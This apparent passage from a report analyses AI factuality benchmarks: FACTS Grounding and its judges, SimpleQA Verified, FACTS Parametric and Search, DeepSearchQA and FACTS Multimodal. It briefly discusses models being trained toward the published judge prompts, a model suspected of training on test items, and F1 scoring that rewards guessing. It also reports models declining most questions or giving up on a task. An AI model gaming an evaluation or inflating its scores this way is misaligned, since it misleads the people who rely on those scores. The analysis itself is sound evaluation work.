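| B | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The filter lowers the score from 92% to 67%. Answer D gets full credit even though two of the three judges marked it as failing the user. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding.

The filter has another weakness. The judges see the user's request but not the document, because their verdicts agreed better with human labels that way. They can recognize an empty answer, but they can't know what the document contained. Suppose a user asks for the key drawbacks of wind energy, and the model lists two minor ones from the report but leaves out the most important. The answer would probably pass because it looks responsive, and FACTS Grounding has no measure of recall beyond this filter. The judges also can't enforce a rule such as "exactly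 three bullet points" when it appears in the instruction and not in the request.

Jacovi and colleagues report that the filter reduced scores by 1% to 5%. The overall averages in their results fell by somewhat less, between 0.4 points for OpenAI's o1-preview and 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The change in rank means little, because the two models were 0.2 points apart before the filter and 0.7 points apart after it, and each score had a margin of error of almost 2 points. The small reductions suggest that these nine models rarely gave answers so evasive that all three judges objected. A model trained specifically to do well on the test might get a different result.

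### What one ungrounded claim costs

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the score depends heavily on answer length. If each claim is grounded with probability *p* and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims passes with probability *pⁿ*.

| Share of claims that are grounded | Answers with 10 claims that pass | Answers with 30 claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
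| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If two models each had 99% of their claims grounded, but one wrote 10 claims per answer and the other 30, their scores would differ by 16 points. Once an answer is full enough to pass the filter, each extra claim can lower the score but not raise it, unlike on F1@K.

Length had a similar effect in HalluHard, a benchmark that researchers in Switzerland and Germany built from three-turn conversations. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, models that reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to make errors.

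The formula also helps interpret the leaderboard. In the first results, the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 83.6%, and o1-preview scored lowest, at 61.7%. If every answer had contained 20 claims, these scores would correspond to about 99.1% and 97.6% of claims being grounded. The 20 is an assumption, and the judges make mistakes, but a gap of 22 points in scores for whole answers can come from a gap of less than 2 points in the share of claims that are grounded. A score of 84% does not mean that 16% of what the model wrote was hallucinated.

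Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 100 answers contain 30 claims each, and 1% of the claims, or 30, are ungrounded. If these were scattered at random, about 26 answers would fail. If they came in groups of three, because the model misread a paragraph and then built on the mistake, at most 10 would fail. The judges' errors also add up. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of well-grounded sentences at random would fail about a quarter of flawless 30-sentence answers.

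An alternative to pass-or-fail scoring is to report the share of sentences that the document supports, as *MedRiskEval* does for its 219 medical examples. It uses a prompt from the FACTS developers to sort sentences into supported, unsupported, contradictory and not needing support. One of the small medical models in the study improved by more than 10% on supported sentences and wrote fewer unsupported ones. Pass-or-fail scoring could miss much of this improvement, because an answer with five ungrounded sentences still fails after the model fixes four of them.

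A sentence average can hide serious failures, though. Suppose two models each write 100 answers of 20 sentences. The first adds one ungrounded sentence to each of 20 answers, while the second invents 5 answers entirely and makes no other mistakes. The first has the better sentence average, at 99% against 95%, but only 80% of its answers pass, compared with 95% of the second's. The pass rate matters more to a lawyer who wants to use a summary without checking it, because it estimates how often the whole answer is safe to rely on. Someone who plans to check and edit the summary would care more about how many sentences need fixing.

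### Version 2 has the same questions but new judges

In December 2025, FACTS Grounding became one of the four parts of the FACTS Benchmark Suite. Cheng and colleagues state that its prompts are the same as in version 1, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), calls the new version "extended". The number of public grounding examples is also unchanged at 860, which is what remains of the suite's 3,513 public examples after subtracting those of the other three parts (1,052, 890 and 711).

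Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' prompt. They chose this pair because it matched human ratings better than the alternatives on a new set of 320 answers. An answer still fails if it contains one ungrounded claim, and evasive answers are still filtered out, now by the same two judges. The researchers don't say whether both judges must agree to disqualify an answer, but this seems likely because they describe the overall approach as unchanged.

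Plotting scores from the two versions as one series would wrongly suggest that grounding had suddenly become much worse. *FACTS Grounding*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site LLM Stats, lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, which is probably a version 1 score. Cheng and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2% on version 2. Some of the difference could come from changes between the preview and the later model, but the two versions use the same questions, so most of it probably comes from the new judging.

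The top scores from December 2024 and March 2026 aren't directly comparable either. The best model scored 83.6% at the launch in December 2024. In March 2026 the leader was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). GPT-5.2 may well be the better grounded of the two, but a fair comparison would need the same judges to mark both models' answers, which is possible because the questions haven't changed. Google DeepMind describes version 2 as replacing the original benchmark, so a score published without a version number needs checking before anyone compares it with another.

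### Have the models seen the documents before?

The documents come from the web, so many were probably in the models' training data, which is a form of contamination. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this and give three reasons why the benchmark is still useful.

DeepMind's best argument for using documents that models may have already read is that the requests and instructions were new. People often want help with a document that has been online for years, and a model that has read the document has still never seen that question about it. This was a good argument in December 2024, but the public half of the benchmark has been online since then. *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples* contains the documents, the requests and the judges' prompts. Developers may have accidentally trained newer models on all of this, and they could use the judges' prompts to train a model toward answers that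 pass. Only the private half protects against this. Kaggle now owns that half, but to test a model that runs only on a company's servers, it has to send the private prompts there, so the protection also depends on the company not keeping them.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that the test measures something pretraining doesn't teach, namely staying within a document even when it conflicts with what the model has learned. This is partly right, because training on a topic can hurt a model's score by giving it more outside facts to add. But the judges score only the finished answer, which doesn't show whether a claim came from the document or from memory. Most web documents agree with what a model has learned, and a remembered fact passes if it also appears in the document. Documents with deliberately altered facts, like the Mars Olympics in HalluLens, would show which source the model used,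 but the FACTS contractors used unaltered web material.

The remaining argument, that no leading model has an advantage because they all train on huge amounts of web text, doesn't convince me for comparisons over time. A model from 2026 could have seen the public examples, unlike a model from 2024. Even models of the same age differ in what they trained on and when their data end.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private halves can help check for contamination, but the scores can also differ for other reasons. In the launch results, averaged over the three judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% on the public half and 70.9% on the private half, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% and 76.9%. The halves differed by 2.2 points or less for the other seven models. Leaked requests can't explain the Claude gaps, because nobody outside the project had seen the public examples when these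 models were trained. Perhaps the private half happens to contain more material that Claude models handle badly, even though Jacovi and colleagues used balanced random sampling to divide the examples. A 5-point gap in a newer model therefore wouldn't prove contamination. A change in the public-private gap from one of a developer's models to the next would be better evidence, provided the judges stayed the same.

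### What the test doesn't cover

Like AIS, FACTS Grounding doesn't check whether the document is true. An answer passes if it repeats an outdated medical guideline from the document, and fails if the model corrects the guideline from memory. A high score therefore isn't evidence that a model's medical or legal answers are right.

The contractors also had to avoid requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics, logical reasoning, or an interpretation of the author's tone or intent. The researchers then checked every example by hand and discarded those that broke the rules, along with scanned documents that had become unreadable. These rules make the verdicts easier to defend, since a judge can usually point to a passage, but they also exclude much of what professionals do with documents. For example, a financial analyst reading an annual report will often want to know how fast costs grew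 compared with sales, a figure the report may never state.

Every request in FACTS Grounding can be answered from its document. The test therefore doesn't show how a model responds when the answer is missing, such as when a contract doesn't cover the user's question. The risk of a made-up answer is especially high in those cases. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can find the right document.

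FACTS Grounding doesn't require the model to cite anything. An answer can pass without showing which paragraph supports which claim, so the benchmark tests grounding but not attribution. HalluHard checks both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The Decoder reports that on research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, but claims that the source didn't support only fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Those questions are much harder than the ones in FACTS Grounding, and the model had to find its own sources. Still, the results suggest that staying within a source remains difficult even after a model has found a real one, so it is worth testing separately.

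Finally, FACTS Grounding penalizes all errors equally. One public example is a request to summarize a study from Foch Hospital in France that compared pregnancy outcomes in women over 40 with those in younger women. If the document doesn't mention where in France the hospital is, a summary that correctly places it near Paris should fail. A summary that reverses the results, leading a 42-year-old reader to think her risk of complications is lower than a younger woman's, should also fail.

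## How do the other benchmarks test memory, search and images?

Unlike FACTS Grounding, which gives the model a document to work from, Google's other factuality benchmarks require the model to supply the facts itself. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric test what it can recall from its weights, FACTS Search and DeepSearchQA test what it can find on the web, and FACTS Multimodal tests how it answers questions about images. Except in FACTS Multimodal, every question has a short answer or a list of answers, so the judge model compares the response with a reference instead of checking dozens of claims.

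### OpenAI's SimpleQA and its faults

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned version of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI collected the questions. An annotator wrote a question with a single, lasting answer and linked to a page that supported it. OpenAI kept the question only if a second annotator independently gave the same answer. To make sure the question was hard, the first annotator also saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to start again if all four were right.

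A third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and Wei and colleagues estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the set was faulty. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found a bigger problem in the annotators' choice of questions. They counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and about seven that ask which episode of *South Park* something happens in. Many questions share a source page. Nearly a third of the answers are dates, so a model that is bad with dates would look worse overall than it should.

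The cleaning removed more than three quarters of the questions:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions that closely resemble others | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the answer types and topics | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
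| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 |

The check for conflicting sources removed 145 questions, 12% of those left at that point, which is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The order of the steps may explain some of the difference. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they had preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all failed. Good models will usually "fail" a question whose reference answer is wrong, so this preference would have raised the share of bad questions before the check.

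Cleaning the original set made the test easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 55.1 to 58.4. The last step made it harder again, and the model's F1 fell to 55.6 on the final 1,000 questions. The scores therefore depend partly on how the test was designed, and a score of 55 doesn't mean that a model gets 45% of ordinary questions wrong.

### Grading a short answer

The judge model, GPT-4.1 in Haas and colleagues' tests, marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's instructions required numbers to match the reference to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues instead gave each numerical answer its own acceptable range: exact for small counts, about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. For example, the reference length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, and an answer of 103 km now passes. This change alone raised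 Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 by 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions. Some of the ranges are oddly wide, such as for a question that asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, where an answer off by 100,000 would pass.

Another change applies to responses that list several candidate answers. The model must settle on one, which the judge then grades. If it doesn't, the response counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses.

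The judge ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference, so a response can name the right person and get other details of his life wrong without losing credit. On FACTS Grounding, one unsupported detail makes the whole answer fail. Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that do well on short questions make fewer errors in long answers.

Models with search tools answer nearly all SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, so the score is only meaningful when a model answers from memory.

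### FACTS Parametric asks what people want to know

FACTS Parametric starts from questions that many people have shown an interest in, whereas SimpleQA's annotators made up their own. Some of the FACTS Parametric questions still look like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Popular questions tend to be easy, so Cheng and colleagues chose the least common topics among those that qualified. One public question is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American detective series from the 1970s (Tommy Morgan).

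The selection had several stages:

1. Language models picked out questions that ask for one stable fact with one clear answer.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, gave each question a provisional answer. Cheng and colleagues kept the question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported that answer.
3. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) tried the question without search. If any of them matched the provisional answer, the question was out.
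4. Three human annotators checked each remaining question and answer against the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact. They could make simple corrections, which a further annotator then reviewed.

This left 2,104 questions, half of them public and half private. Because nearly all developers train their models on Wikipedia, a wrong answer probably means the model failed to retain or recall something in its training data. SimpleQA's sources are more scattered, so some of its facts may never have been in a model's training data.

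The private half also gives FACTS Parametric an advantage over SimpleQA Verified, whose questions all come from a set that OpenAI had already published. In *SimpleQA Verified*, which presents its own runs of the test, the research organization Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the test's questions.

### What a guess is worth

Cheng and colleagues report *accuracy* over all questions, *attempted accuracy* over those the model tried to answer, and the F1 score of the two. They also report the *hedging rate*, the share of questions the model declined to answer. The FACTS leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, which counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

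These are four models' results on FACTS Parametric, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the percentages of correct answers and declined questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hedging rate | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 31 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 24.2 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 70 |

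OpenAI's o3 beats GPT-5 on accuracy by about one correct answer per 100 questions, but it also gives about ten more wrong answers, so most users would probably prefer GPT-5. The gap in wrong answers is much larger between GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Their accuracy is almost the same, but Grok 4 Fast gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

Attempted accuracy has the same weakness as precision, and F1, the compromise, still leaves a lot of room for guessing. If *c* is the share of all questions a model answers correctly and *a* is the share it attempts, then

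$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

A guess raises F1 on average when its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, as with an extra claim in a short answer under F1@K. This threshold is about 30% for GPT-5 and 12% for GPT-5 mini, so a weaker model can raise its score with guesses that are less likely to be right.

Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with spotting the problem, suggest an alternative without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p* points. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), whatever else the model has answered. On the figures above, GPT-5 overtakes o3 once *p* is more than about 0.13, or roughly an eighth of the point earned for a correct answer. At *p* = 9, a model needs an attempted accuracy above 90% to score above zero. None of the 15 models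 that Cheng and colleagues tested on FACTS Parametric reaches this, and the highest, Gemini 3 Pro, gets 77.6%. The drawback is that someone has to choose *p*, and the right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do where the model is used.

When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions plainly, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so the accuracy figures partly measured how willing each model was to answer. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's single best guess. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. This is a sensible way to compare how much knowledge models have stored, but it no longer shows whether a model declines when it doesn't know the answer. The new scores also aren't comparable with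 those from runs without the instruction.

### FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine

To test searching, a benchmark needs questions that models can't answer from memory. Nobody can guarantee this for every model, because each has different training data. Cheng and colleagues therefore rely on obscure subjects and on questions that take several steps. The 1,884 questions come in four subsets:

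| Subset | Questions | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | human writers | How many solo studio albums had the most-followed person on Instagram in 2017 released by then? (two) |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Wikipedia questions, automatically made harder | In which month of 2017 did the drug with a certain database number get a European orphan drug designation? (October) |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini, from several Wikipedia articles | What do the birth years of three Olympic boxers add up to? (5821) |
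| KG Hops | 356 | chained lookups in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things | What was the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*? (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

Half of the benchmark's questions are in Wiki Two-Hop. Cheng and colleagues made these by replacing the subject of a simple question with a description. In their example, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Ono married three times, so the new question has more than one possible answer. Three human raters checked every question in the benchmark to catch such cases. A question stayed only if all three found its answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

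All models search through Brave, a search engine Google doesn't own. They receive the same description of the tool and decide when to use it. This makes the comparison fair, but the results don't show how Gemini performs with Google Search, which is what users of Google's products get.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83.8%, and averaged 3.4 searches per question. Grok 4 Fast searched the most, averaging 4.7 times per question, and had an accuracy of 67.3%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy was only 69.8% because it declined 22% of the questions, but it answered 8% wrongly, compared with about 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who can't easily check the answers might reasonably choose Claude 4.5 Sonnet despite its much lower accuracy.

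### DeepSearchQA asks for complete lists

Much real research aims to produce a list, and *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with 900 tasks, some with a single answer and others with many. One task is to list all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. A model has to collect the candidates, check each against the three conditions and decide when it has found them all. Before the release, three reviewers researched every task without seeing the reference answer, and the team resolved any differences or dropped the task.

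For each task, the judge model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) matches the items on the tested model's list with those on the reference list, which gives a precision, a recall and an F1. If a model is asked for the planets of the Solar System and adds Pluto to the correct eight, its precision is 8/9, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.94. Gupta and colleagues also report how many lists are fully correct, and this list would not count. They call adding extra items like this "hedging", but on the short-answer tests the word means declining to answer.

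At launch, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, a system that plans and runs long searches, had an average F1 of 81.9, but only 66.1% of its answers were fully correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had an average F1 of 79.0, with 65.2% fully correct. The share of fully correct answers matters more to someone who needs the complete list, because a list that is missing one country can still look complete.

One task depended on airport punctuality figures from a US government website. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that seemed to contain the data, replied that it couldn't open the file and stopped. The Gemini agent couldn't open it either, but looked elsewhere and got part of the answer. On a task about freight in EU countries, the Gemini agent identified the right countries but couldn't find exact tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly.

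Gupta and colleagues conclude that research agents do better than plain reasoning models. This holds for Google, whose agent scored 66.1% fully correct against 56.6% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It does not hold for OpenAI, whose reasoning model GPT-5 scored 59.4% while its older agent, o3 Deep Research, scored only 44.2%. The age of the underlying model seems to matter at least as much as the agent built around it.

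Developers have since reported much higher scores for their own models. LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931 in June 2026, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* listed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 95.0 out of 100 in July. LLM Stats had no verified results for any model, and Moonshot didn't disclose the software around its model or who graded the answers. The test is also exposed to leaks, because anyone can download a file called "DSQA-full" from Google's *deepsearchqa* page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. An agent with web access could in principle find the test while searching.

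### FACTS Multimodal grades answers about images

The image test has 1,522 questions, 711 public and 811 private. One question shows a small brown butterfly on a leaf and asks for its genus, which is *Racta*. To answer, a model has to see the relevant features and know which genus they belong to. You can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model missed the features or didn't know the genus.

Human annotators wrote a list of facts for each question and marked some of them as essential. A judge model then checks each answer against two criteria. To pass *Coverage*, the answer must include at least about half of the essential facts. To pass *No-Contradiction*, it must not conflict with the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both.

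For a photograph of a mural by Kay Rosen, one model described the painted letters correctly and covered all four essential facts. It then added that the artist's signature was in white in the corner of the mural. According to the annotators' list, her name is in black below the mural, so the answer failed even though the signature wasn't an essential fact. As on FACTS Grounding, every added detail risks an error, but here a model also fails if it leaves out too much, as when it admits it can't identify the butterfly.

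| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | No-Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 68.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 57.8% | 32.0% |

The Gemini models include more of what is on the annotators' list, and GPT-5 contradicts the list less often. Accuracy scores have a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so the test doesn't distinguish between the top three models. It does distinguish them from Grok 4, which covers nearly as much as GPT-5 but contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge in two out of three answers.

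### Choosing questions that models fail

SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search use questions chosen partly by what some model got wrong. This keeps the tests hard but disadvantages the models used for filtering, and perhaps their successors. The scores on SimpleQA Verified partly fit this. GPT-4o, which was used for filtering, scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another filtering model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash was also used for filtering, and the scores of its successors, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely changed.

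For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by filtering with open-weight models, while the leaderboard results they report are for proprietary models. But they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply the provisional answers. If it found nothing on Wikipedia to support its answer, the question was removed before a human saw it. The test may therefore contain fewer questions on topics Gemini struggles with even when it can search, which could raise Gemini's score slightly.

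FACTS Search filtered its questions in ways that put Gemini models at a disadvantage. The human writers had to confirm that Gemini 1.5 couldn't answer their questions. For Wiki Multi-Doc, Cheng and colleagues removed questions that Gemini could solve with ordinary web search, and at the end they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had two of the lowest accuracies on this test, and the filtering may be part of the reason. If so, some of a later Gemini model's improvement over them would only reflect the absence of this disadvantage.

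Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises the broader concern that Google both runs the benchmark and competes on it. The article credits the researchers with using outside sources, keeping a private set and documenting their method, but calls for replication by people with no ties to an AI company. Publishing each model's results with and without the Gemini-filtered questions would be an easy first step.

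### What the FACTS Score averages away

The FACTS Score is the plain average of four accuracies, one each for documents, images, memory and search. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, is (69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8)/4, or 68.8. Some of the results from December 2025 show how much this number can hide:

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
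| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |

o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have almost the same FACTS Score, but o3 recalls nearly twice as many facts, and Claude stays within its document far more often. For an office that only uses models with documents and web search, the average of those two columns would be 67.7 for Claude and 55.5 for o3. Gemini 3 Pro leads overall by a wide margin, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro is better at sticking to a document. So, apparently, is the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its lead of 0.9 points is within the margin of error.

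Weighting the tests equally is also not entirely neutral. Each test's difficulty depends on how its makers chose the questions, and "accurate" means one correct fact on FACTS Parametric but an answer with no ungrounded claims on FACTS Grounding. The average also relies on plain accuracy, which counts only correct answers. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast therefore get practically the same credit for memory, although they give 16 and 70 wrong answers per 100 questions, respectively. Cheng and colleagues say that the separate results are more informative than the average.

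As of March 2026, the Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Search (85.56%) and Parametric (78.93%), and GPT-5.2 first on Grounding.

### Facts that change

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the suite doesn't cover video or fast-changing information. All the tests of memory and search avoid answers that may change, not just those that change quickly. SimpleQA's writers had to ask about lasting facts, the FACTS Search raters rejected answers that might change within five years, and DeepSearchQA ties its tasks to dated sources such as a particular census.

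This makes practical sense, because correct responses would be marked wrong if the reference answer went out of date. Even DeepSearchQA's answers can become outdated if a website changes or disappears, and Gupta and colleagues expect to review them from time to time. But people often search because something may have changed, such as a train timetable, a tax rate or the name of a minister. A model that repeats an old page as current would make the same kind of mistake as the one that placed the latest Summer Olympics in Tokyo, and FACTS Search contains hardly any questions that could expose it.

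## How often are the automatic judges wrong?

In Google's tests, the judge models chosen for FACTS Grounding passed between a third and just over half of the answers people marked as ungrounded. They failed between 5% and 27% of the answers people marked as grounded. Errors this common shrink the gaps between models' scores and limit how high a score can go.

### The judges of version 1

Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on a private set of answers. They give its size as 402, but their percentages fit 406 answers, of which 62 were ungrounded and 344 grounded. These are the results for the prompts they chose:

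| Judge | Ungrounded answers it passed | Grounded answers it failed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 of 62 (56%) | 18 of 344 (5%) | 71.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 of 62 (45%) | 39 of 344 (11%) | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 62 (32%) | 59 of 344 (17%) | 69.7 |

*Macro-F1* is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting grounded answers and one for spotting ungrounded ones. The researchers used it because plain accuracy is misleading when most answers are grounded. A judge that called every answer grounded would have been right on 85% of this set, more often than Claude or GPT-4o, but its macro-F1 would have been only 46.

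The error rates depended heavily on the prompt. With a template taken from SimpleQA, GPT-4o accepted 61 of the 62 ungrounded answers. With a prompt that included a double-check, it accepted only 11 but rejected 39% of the grounded ones. Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompts on the same answers they used to measure the error rates, so the published rates are probably slightly too low.

The filter for evasive answers is even weaker. Its test set had 450 answers, and the error rates fit a split into classes of 150 and 300. The paper doesn't define the classes, but the numbers only make sense if the 150 were evasive. On that reading, Claude missed 63% of the evasive answers, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. The filter rejects an answer only if all three judges object, so it would have caught at most 19% of them. Its small effect on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that models rarely give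 evasive answers.

### Stricter judges in version 2

For version 2, Cheng and colleagues tested old and new judges on 320 answers. They don't list how many ungrounded answers each judge passed, but the number follows from the precision and recall they report. Here recall is the share of grounded answers that the judge passed, and precision is the share of passed answers that were grounded. The printed class ratio, 79:19, doesn't add up to 100, but 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers fit all the results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a recall of 83.33% and a precision of 85.71%,

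$$0.8333 \times 252 = 210, \qquad \frac{210}{0.8571} = 245, \qquad 245 - 210 = 35$$

So it passed 245 answers, 35 of them wrongly. It must have caught the other 33 ungrounded answers, which makes 243 correct verdicts out of 320, or 75.94%, matching the accuracy in the paper. By the same steps, GPT-5 passed 205 answers, 22 of them wrongly.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers it passed (of 68) | Grounded answers it failed (of 252) | Macro-F1 |
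|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 35 (51%) | 42 (17%) | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 (new) | 22 (32%) | 69 (27%) | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o (old) | 48 (71%) | 29 (12%) | 59.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 58 (85%) | 3 (1%) | 56.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 49 (72%) | 54 (21%) | 53.2 |

The new pair's macro-F1 is 5.5 points above the best of the three old judges and 8.7 points above their average. Much of this improvement comes from being stricter. GPT-5 wrongly passed 49 answers and wrongly failed 18 with the old prompt, but wrongly passed 22 and wrongly failed 69 with the new one. When GPT-5 now fails an answer, the human label agrees only 40% of the time, compared with 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing every answer would still have been more accurate (79%) than using either model.

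All the old judges missed a larger share of ungrounded answers here than in their own validation set, perhaps because newer models make subtler mistakes. The rates are imprecise because they are based on only 68 ungrounded answers. The 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash has a margin of error of about 12 points.

On average, the old judges passed 86% of these 320 answers and the new judges passed 70%. Changing the judges alone therefore lowered the pass rate by 16 points, which is enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scores so much lower on version 2 than its preview did in the earlier listing.

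### What the errors do to a score

Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are truly grounded. Let FNR (the false negative rate) be the share of grounded answers that the judge fails, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of ungrounded answers that it passes. Leaving aside the filter for evasive answers, the expected score is

$$\text{measured score} = p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

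As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro fails 5.2% of the responses that should pass and passes 56.5% of those that should fail. At those rates, a model whose true score is 80% gets 0.8 × 0.948 + 0.2 × 0.565, or about 87%, and a model whose true score is 70% gets about 83%. The 10-point gap between the two models shrinks to about 4 points.

Averaging the judges gives the following results, using each version's own validation set:

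| True score | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | Average of the three version 1 judges | Average of the two version 2 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 89% | 78% |
| 80% | 87% | 80% | 71% |
| 70% | 83% | 76% | 67% |
| 0% | 56% | 45% | 42% |

Based on these figures, a model that always stuck to its document would score only 78% on version 2. Cheng and colleagues say the suite leaves considerable room for improvement because the best model averages only 69%. There may be less room on the grounding test, where GPT-5.2 already scores 76%, close to the 78% maximum.

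The formula can also be turned around. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured score} - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}}$$

They also show how to account for uncertainty in the judges' error rates. A measured score of 87% from Gemini 1.5 Pro becomes 80% after correction, plus or minus roughly 9 points. The margins on the leaderboard are about 2 points, which is what the number of questions alone would produce, so they leave out most of the uncertainty.

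### Why one correction doesn't fit every model

Using the same error rates for every model assumes that a judge grades all of them equally well, which may not be true. One model might make obvious errors while another makes subtle ones, and longer answers give a judge more sentences to flag wrongly. A judge may also favor answers written in its own style.

The FACTS results suggest that the assumption fails. If the version 2 error rates applied to every model, none could score below about 42%, because the judges would pass that share of ungrounded answers. But o3 scored 36.2% and o4 mini 29.3%. The filter for evasive answers may partly explain these low scores, but the judges probably also caught a larger share of these two models' errors than of the errors in the validation set.

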